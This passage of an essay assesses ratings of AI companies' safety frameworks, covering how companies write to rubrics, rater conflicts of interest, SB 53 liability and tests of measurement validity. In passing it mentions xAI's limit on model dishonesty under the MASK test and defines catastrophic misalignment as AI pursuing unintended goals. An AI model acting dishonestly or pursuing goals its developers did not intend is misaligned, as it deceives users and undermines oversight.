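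Companies that want higher scores have plenty of text to copy from one another's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, while the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, scores 34%. They present this as evidence that companies could do better now, and they publish the relevant quotations. They also acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation.

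### New disclosures in the transparency index

Companies earned an average of 14.2 points on the 2024 transparency index from information they newly disclosed for it. Three of the companies were scored on the same model and indicators as in 2023, which makes it easier to see what changed.

| Company | Model | 2023 score | 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
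| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs gained six of the seven points for computing resources. It could not change how it had already trained Jurassic-2, so those six points must come from better disclosure. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate. Giving a point for this makes sense in a transparency index but not in a safety score.

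The largest group of new disclosures concerned data labour, the work of people who write or label training data. Bommasani and colleagues explain that this was mainly because several companies clarified that they used no such labour. Companies also tended to choose the easier items. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and only four had evaluated intentional ones. Companies may have been seeking easy points, but some told the researchers that they lacked the information for certain indicators and that producing it would be costly.

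It is also unclear how much of the change the ranking caused. Bommasani and colleagues compare their index with an audit of facial recognition by Raji and Buolamwini. In that audit, three previously audited companies had considerably reduced their systems' performance gaps between demographic groups, while two newly audited companies had gaps about as large as the first three once had. That is decent evidence that the earlier audit led to real improvement. The same comparison gives almost no such evidence for the transparency index, because the six developers new to it in 2024 scored only about a point below the eight returning ones. The newcomers could have read the 2023 indicators too, and some developers took part because their customers had asked about transparency.

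In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports outscored the others most on upstream indicators, which cover inputs such as training data and computing power. Companies with their own reports were the only ones to earn a point on 59% of upstream indicators, compared with 17% of indicators about the model and 22% of those about its use. Better disclosure would produce this pattern, because outsiders can rarely find out about a company's inputs for themselves.

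Companies also show clear signs of writing to the rubric. The 2025 team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and Wan and colleagues report that IBM, the top scorer, copied their format in almost every answer. But IBM's answers also contained facts, such as an estimated cost of $10 million for its model. Companies also wrote a good deal that earned no points. Anthropic, for example, gave the same statement about proprietary information for 27 indicators.

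Some companies respond to a rating by not taking part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. The team still scored six of the 16 companies that did not submit reports in 2025.

The index provides good evidence that disclosure has improved, but little evidence that practice has. It is also of little use for detecting empty promises, because most of its indicators cover facts. A company that makes up the size of its training data is lying, but one that promises tests it doesn't expect to run may never have to admit it.

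### G42 and its adviser

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes that don't explain what SaferAI contributed, whether G42 paid for the help, or whether the people who advised G42 also scored its framework.

G42's rank may mean that good advice produced a good framework. But the advisers could also have steered the text towards criteria they knew well, or the coders could have read familiar passages generously. The score is consistent with all three explanations, and it can't be compared with a grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel because the institute doesn't grade G42.

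Generous coding would have to be fairly widespread to explain G42's three-point lead over Meta. Coders would have had to place G42 one 25-point level too high on criteria worth 12% of the total, or about eight of the 65 criteria if the weights were equal. G42's total of 24% is less than half of what it could have earned by matching its peers' best passages, so G42 did not write the whole framework to fit the rubric. These figures don't rule out a smaller bias.

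Credit rating agencies face the same conflict, and US rules forbid them from rating a company they have advised on its structure or activities. Under a similar rule, SaferAI would have to leave G42 out of its ranking or have outsiders score G42's framework. The outsiders would also need to score several other frameworks, without seeing SaferAI's scores, so that readers could tell whether they were stricter than SaferAI in general or only with G42.

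If a rater can't arrange this, it should at least name its advisers, disclose any payment to them and keep them out of scoring and review. The transparency index's team offers a partial model. When one of its authors took a job at Google in October 2025, the team disclosed the date, stated that he had no further part in the project and had a colleague review his contributions. Public advice, such as SaferAI's published suggestions for improvement, is less of a problem because every company can use it.

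### Pressure on the World Bank's ranking

A rated party can also put pressure on the rater. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the bank had hired to investigate irregularities in the data, reported that senior bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. The bank was then seeking support for a capital increase, and China was an important participant in the talks. Staff changed some of China's data, which raised its score by less than one point out of 100 and moved it from 85th to 78th.

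The investigators also found that staff had altered data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the China changes, disputed the findings about her role. The bank discontinued the index in September 2021. Outside economists who reviewed the index that year objected that the bank was scoring governments while selling them advice on improving their scores.

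No similar manipulation of the AI ratings is known, but they share some of the same weaknesses. The top two companies in SaferAI's rating have such close scores that a small favour to one could change which comes first. The Future of Life Institute relies on companies to answer its survey, which gives the companies some leverage. The best protection is to publish the evidence for every score, as SaferAI does, because readers can then check an altered score against the quoted text.

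### Fines for breaking a firm promise

Firm wording earns companies higher ratings, but it may also expose them to fines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Lawyers therefore can't advise a large developer to publish nothing, but they can advise it to write "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause if X", which would leave the state almost nothing to enforce.

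The transparency index provides some evidence that legal risk can matter more to companies than their ranking. Between 2023 and 2024, average scores rose in every area except access to training data, where they fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low disclosure to legal risks, because the data may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

The incentive to avoid firm promises may be weaker under SB 53. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise once, the expected fine is at most $100,000, although a court case and bad publicity could cost far more. But the reward from ratings is also small. Raising the score for a pause policy from 25% to 50% adds only 0.8 points to a company's total in SaferAI's rating, and keeping the promise could mean stopping a training run. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability,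 but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability.

Some companies have loosened their frameworks since the law took effect, including Anthropic in February 2026 and xAI in June, when it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty.

The timing doesn't show that the law was responsible. OpenAI's April 2025 revision came months before California passed the law, yet by Zhu's count it had almost the same ratio of weakened to strengthened commitments as Anthropic's. By August 2025, xAI had also softened its promise to notify law enforcement. Anthropic attributed its new pause policy to competition rather than liability. xAI's removal of its numerical limit fits the legal explanation best, because a regulator could have checked the number, but xAI published no reason for the change. A better test would compare revisions by developers that face the fines with revisions by smaller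 developers that don't.

Companies may also split their promises between documents. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework for the California law. If the fines apply only to such a document, a company could make cautious promises there and bolder ones in the policy that raters score, which would have less legal force.

### Hiding, rotating and checking

A company can't write to criteria it hasn't seen, so a rater could keep them secret until it has scored the frameworks, then publish them with the reasons for each score. Readers could then check the scores, though companies would still have no guidance before the deadline. Permanent secrecy would be worse because readers couldn't check the scores, companies that wanted to improve would have to guess how, and manipulation like that at the World Bank would be harder to detect.

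SaferAI could also publish 50 of its 65 criteria in advance and hide the other 15, chosen at random, until after scoring. If a company improved much more on the published criteria than on the hidden ones, it probably wrote with the rubric in mind. If the criteria have equal weights and independent coding errors of about 14 points each, the gap would have to be at least about 12 points to be clearly more than chance. Even then, the improvement could be real, because a company that honestly follows SaferAI's advice will also improve most on the criteria it can see.

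Rotating the criteria makes old wording less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. It does little if companies see the new criteria before they write. The transparency index had new indicators in 2025, but IBM still gained 31 points because participating companies received the indicators and the sample answers in advance.

Checking conduct is the most direct way to expose an empty promise, but raters have to be careful how they score the result. If they deduct points for broken promises and ignore missing ones, they reward vagueness just as a fine does. Suppose a kept promise earns one point, a missing promise zero and a broken one minus one. A company with a probability *q* of breaking the promise can expect

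(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

points from making it. It gains from any promise it is more likely than not to keep, and loses from one it will probably break. If a broken promise merely scored zero, the company would gain from promising even when it had a 90% chance of failing.

Outsiders can check only some of what a company does, such as whether it published a model card when it released a model. They can rarely check its internal searches for unknown risks, so a company could earn points for these just by promising them. Raters should therefore publish most of their criteria, hide a few until scoring is over, and give less weight to promises that nobody outside the company can check.

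## Whether the scores measure how binding a text is

Checking a company's conduct can show whether it kept its promises, but not how binding they were, because a company can easily keep a promise that requires almost nothing of it. Researchers have to define "binding" before they can test whether a score measures it.

Adcock and Collier (2002), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels from an idea to a number. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "binding". The systematised concept is the definition one team adopts. Indicators are the team's rules for scoring cases, such as a checklist for pause policies, and scores are the results. A measurement is valid if the scores capture the systematised concept. Adcock and Collier treat disputes about the background concept separately, because two people can agree on the wording of a pause policy and still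 disagree about its score if they define "binding" differently.

### What "binding" can mean

In the sense used so far, a text is binding if it narrows its author's options. Coders can judge this from the text alone.

"Binding" can also mean that breaking the text has legal consequences, which depend on the law as well as the wording. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not a small developer for breaking the same promise in a blog post. To score legal exposure, lawyers would need to estimate how likely a court is to enforce each clause and what the penalty would be. A court ruling could change the score even if the text stayed the same.

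In a third sense, a text is binding if the company will probably do what it wrote. A score for this should use whatever best predicts the company's conduct, including its finances and past record, and might give little weight to the wording.

The invented examples below show how far these meanings can diverge.

| Statement | Narrows options | Legal exposure | Likely to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pause if X", in the framework of a large developer that has broken similar promises | High | High | Low |
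| "We will pause if X", in the blog of a small developer that has always kept its word | High | Low | High |
| "We may consider pausing", in the framework of a large developer that has paused twice before | Low | Low | High |

One score can't serve both an insurer who wants to know the legal exposure and a government that wants to predict conduct when deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises.

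How binding a promise is differs from how well it protects the public. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, graders judge a framework's effectiveness by assuming that the company follows it, so a framework can be rated effective even if it is easy to escape. A binding promise can also be useless. xAI's old limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, for example, was exact enough for outsiders to check. But ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning disasters caused by AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If that is right, the rule didn't make anyone much safer, but it should still get a high bindingness score because it restricted xAI.

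SaferAI's rating has its own systematised concept. Stelling and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Readers may still use the rating to measure how binding a framework is, so it is worth testing for that purpose.

### Five kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain when a measure needs more than one kind of evidence. An employer who tests applicants by having them manipulate blocks only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. A psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety cannot check the scores against any single observation, so has to show that they fit many different facts about anxious people.

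The same distinction applies to commitment scores. If "binding" means that a company will probably do what it wrote, its later conduct is the obvious standard. If it means that the text limits the company's options, there is no agreed standard, so researchers need several kinds of evidence.

| Validation | Test for a commitment score | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Compare the criteria with everything that makes a text easier or harder to escape | The criteria miss exit options, or reward something other than bindingness |
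| Convergent | Ask contract lawyers to rank the same texts by how easily the company could escape them | The lawyers' ranking has little relation to the scores |
| Discriminant | Compare the scores with something that shouldn't matter, such as length | The scores follow length more closely than they follow the lawyers' ranking |
| Known groups | Score contracts and aspirational blog posts under one codebook | The blog posts score as high as the contracts |
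| Predictive | Compare the scores with what companies later do | Companies keep high-scoring promises no more often than they act on low-scoring ones |

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations on validation, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

### One firm promise against 65 criteria

According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers establish content validity by defining the full range of items they care about and sampling from it systematically. SaferAI's range is risk-management practice in industries such as aviation. The range for a measure of bindingness would be all the ways a text can hold its author to a promise or release them from it.

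A company that makes one firm promise can score far lower than a company that makes many weaker ones. Suppose a company's whole framework is an unconditional promise to stop training any model that fails a published test and withdraw it from use. Even with full marks for its pause policy, the company would get only 3.25% from that criterion and almost nothing from the others. Another company that addressed all 65 criteria at the "partially addressed" level would get 25%, one point more than G42, even if none of its promises were as firm as the first company's.

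Discretionary language lowers SaferAI's scores, but a reader who sees 50% on a criterion can't tell whether the company made a firm promise about half the subject or a hedged one about all of it. SaferAI could fix this by scoring coverage and firmness separately for each of its 780 items.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. This weakens safety more than bindingness, because the company would still have to hire an auditor. A danger threshold that no model will ever reach weakens both, because the promise attached to it never takes effect. Coders therefore need some idea of how likely models are to cross a threshold to judge how binding it is.

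### Text scores and conduct scores

Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's rating of texts and the study of conduct against the White House pledges.

| Company | Text score (SaferAI) | Conduct score (White House study) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% |
| Google DeepMind (text), Google (conduct) | 20% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73.3% |
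| Amazon | 18% | 66.7% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This figure is calculated from the published scores, and neither study reports it. The correlation looks like strong evidence that companies with better texts behave better.

But the correlation is based on only eight companies, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. Most of the correlation comes from the highest- and lowest-ranked companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two on both scores, and NVIDIA and Cohere are the bottom two. Among the four companies in between, the correlation is −0.06.

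The texts also came too late to have influenced the conduct. The White House researchers stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, but SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA had not yet published frameworks when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted the existing ones in 2024. If there is a causal link, the conduct may have influenced the texts, because companies find it easy to promise what they already do.

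The two scores also share some evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* looked for proof of conduct in documents that included safety frameworks. A company that had published a framework by the time of the search could get credit in both studies for similar passages.

Publishing habits could explain much of the rest. The conduct score counts only what companies disclosed, and a large company with many policy staff can produce both more disclosures and a fuller framework. The six companies with the highest scores in the White House study all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and they also have the highest text scores of the eight companies in the table. The forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership might raise both scores. Among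 the six members, the correlation is 0.66, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship remains after allowing for a common cause. If *t* is the text score, *c* the conduct score and *p* the amount a company publishes, the formula is

r(tc, allowing for p) = (r_tc − r_tp × r_cp) / √((1 − r_tp²)(1 − r_cp²)),

where each *r* is a correlation between two of them. Nobody has measured *p*. If its correlation with both scores were 0.8, the 0.86 would fall to 0.61. At 0.9 it would fall to 0.26, and at about 0.93 nothing would remain.

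Even a well-supported correlation with conduct would be little evidence that the text score measures how far a text narrows its author's options. Conduct and wording are different qualities, so a very close match might suggest that both scores measure something more general, such as how organised a company is. The conduct score isn't an established standard either. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the risk of relying on such a measure with the example of a psychiatrist who rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. A test that disagreed with that rating might have been the better measure.

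### Length and method

Document length would make a good discriminant check because the words in the twelve frameworks are easy to count. Some correlation between scores and length is reasonable, since exact triggers and deadlines take up space. To test whether coders reward length itself, a team could cut a framework to half its length while keeping every promise, condition and exit option, then give the short version to coders who hadn't seen the original. If its score fell by more than coders normally disagree, the scores would depend partly on words that add no commitment.

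Scores can also agree because they share a method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that they wanted to give researchers a practical procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl's more theoretical account lacked.

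For safety frameworks, the qualities could be bindingness and completeness, and the methods could be a checklist and an expert panel. The table shows two invented sets of results for the checklist's bindingness score.

| Compared with | What the two scores share | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same checklist score, coded again | Quality and method | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The panel's score for bindingness | Quality only | 0.70 | 0.45 |
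| The checklist score for completeness | Method only | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| The panel's score for completeness | Neither | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the repeated coding should have the highest correlation, and it does in both columns. In the good result, two different methods largely agree on which texts are binding. In the bad result, the checklist produces nearly the same scores whether coders are asked to judge bindingness or completeness.

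SaferAI's existing scores can't fill in this table, because they don't separate coverage from firmness.

### Contracts and blog posts

Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale for attitudes to the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who didn't attend. Similar scores in the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale, even though going to church is not the same as having a favourable attitude to it.

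One way to test whether the scores measure how binding a text is would be to score signed contracts or statutes alongside aspirational blog posts. If 20 contracts and 20 posts received about the same scores, the codebook would be seriously flawed.

SaferAI's rating would fail this test simply because the texts cover different subjects. A contract to supply computer chips contains no risk models or red-teaming, so it would score close to zero however tightly it bound the supplier. A fairer test would compare texts on one subject, such as California's law on safety frameworks and companies' blog posts about AI safety. Coders would also need criteria that apply to any author, such as whether a clause has a trigger and who can waive it.

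The scores for contracts and blog posts should overlap a little, because some contracts let one party act "in its sole discretion" and some blog posts contain a firm date. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough match between scores and groups, and regard too close a match as a sign that the test is partly invalid. If every contract outscored every post, coders might be responding to numbered clauses and the word "shall" rather than to how binding the text is. The team could remove the numbering and replace "shall" with "will" before coding.

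Passing this test is weak evidence, since a program that counted firm verbs would probably pass it too. A harder version would compare pairs of texts that are identical except that one lets the chief executive waive the main promise. A valid measure would score the text with the waiver lower, whereas the verb-counting program would give both the same score.

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

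Predictive validation can be complicated, because it can be hard to tell whether a company did what it wrote. For example, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a system card, also called a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

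Stelling and colleagues treat the missing card for Grok 4 as a broken commitment in xAI's framework. But the only version public at the time was a draft from February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results for major releases. The draft also covered only models "not currently in development", and outsiders can't easily tell whether work on Grok 4 had started when the draft came out. So releasing Grok 4 without a card may not have broken the draft's terms.

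Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the draft. However, xAI had written these thresholds as "X%", with figures such as 30% only as examples, and intended to set the real ones later. xAI's clearest lapse was taking six months to publish an updated framework that it had planned to publish within three.

xAI had made a clearer promise elsewhere. According to Nolan, the commitments it signed in Seoul in 2024 included disclosing what its models can do and being open about its risk assessments. Releasing Grok 4 without a card is easier to describe as a breach of those commitments than of the draft.

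Even if xAI breached its framework with Grok 4, that would hardly count against SaferAI's score. SaferAI gave the 16% to xAI's final framework of August 2025, which didn't exist when Grok 4 came out. The score is also below the median of 18%, and if the scores are predictive, readers should expect low-scoring companies to break promises.

A single breach by a high-scoring company wouldn't refute the score either. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a child with an IQ of 135 whose teachers complain that the child is stupid. They would look for other influences on the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinions rather than conclude that the test had failed. A company may likewise break a firm promise under commercial pressure. Suppose companies break 20% of high-scoring promises if the score predicts conduct and 30% if it doesn't. A reader who thought both possibilities equally likely would still give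 the score a 40% chance of being predictive after one breach.

If a text is binding to the extent that it narrows a company's options, a breach isn't evidence against the score, because a company can only break a promise that rules something out. Of two companies that take the same safety measures, the one with the firmer text may therefore have more recorded breaches.

| | Company A | Company B |
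|---|---|---|
| Measures firmly promised | 20 | 2 |
| Measures left to the company's discretion | 0 | 18 |
| Measures taken | 18 | 10 |
| Firm promises broken | 2 | 1 |

Company A breaks twice as many promises but takes almost twice as many safety measures. Researchers should therefore check the same list of actions for every company, whether or not the company promised them.

Scorers also have to define what counts as keeping a commitment before they check whether a company kept it. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing the system cards for them. A late card would pass a test that requires only publication but fail one that requires publication on the day of release.

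### Comparing clauses within one framework

xAI's later conduct doesn't follow its wording closely. It published its first model card in August 2025, along with a final framework that still described procedures xAI (2025) "may utilize". By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included assessments of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities carried out under the framework. A company can do more than weak wording requires, so a score based on wording alone will sometimes predict conduct badly.

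Comparing whole companies is also a weak test. With twelve companies, the rank correlation between scores and later conduct would have to reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, differences in company size or publishing habits could explain the correlation.

A better method is to compare firm and discretionary clauses in the same framework. In its June 2026 framework, for example, xAI (2026) wrote that it "will" conduct a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and that it "may" also run smaller evaluations. Both clauses come from the same company, so its size and culture can't explain a difference in how often it acts on each kind. If researchers checked 100 clauses of each kind across several companies and found that companies had acted on 80% of the firm ones and 65% of the discretionary ones, the gap would be unlikely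 to be due to chance.

Companies may write "will" only where they already intended to act. Researchers could allow for this by recording what each company did before it adopted a clause containing that word. If a company had always run annual assessments, continuing to run them would be no evidence that the word "will" had any effect.
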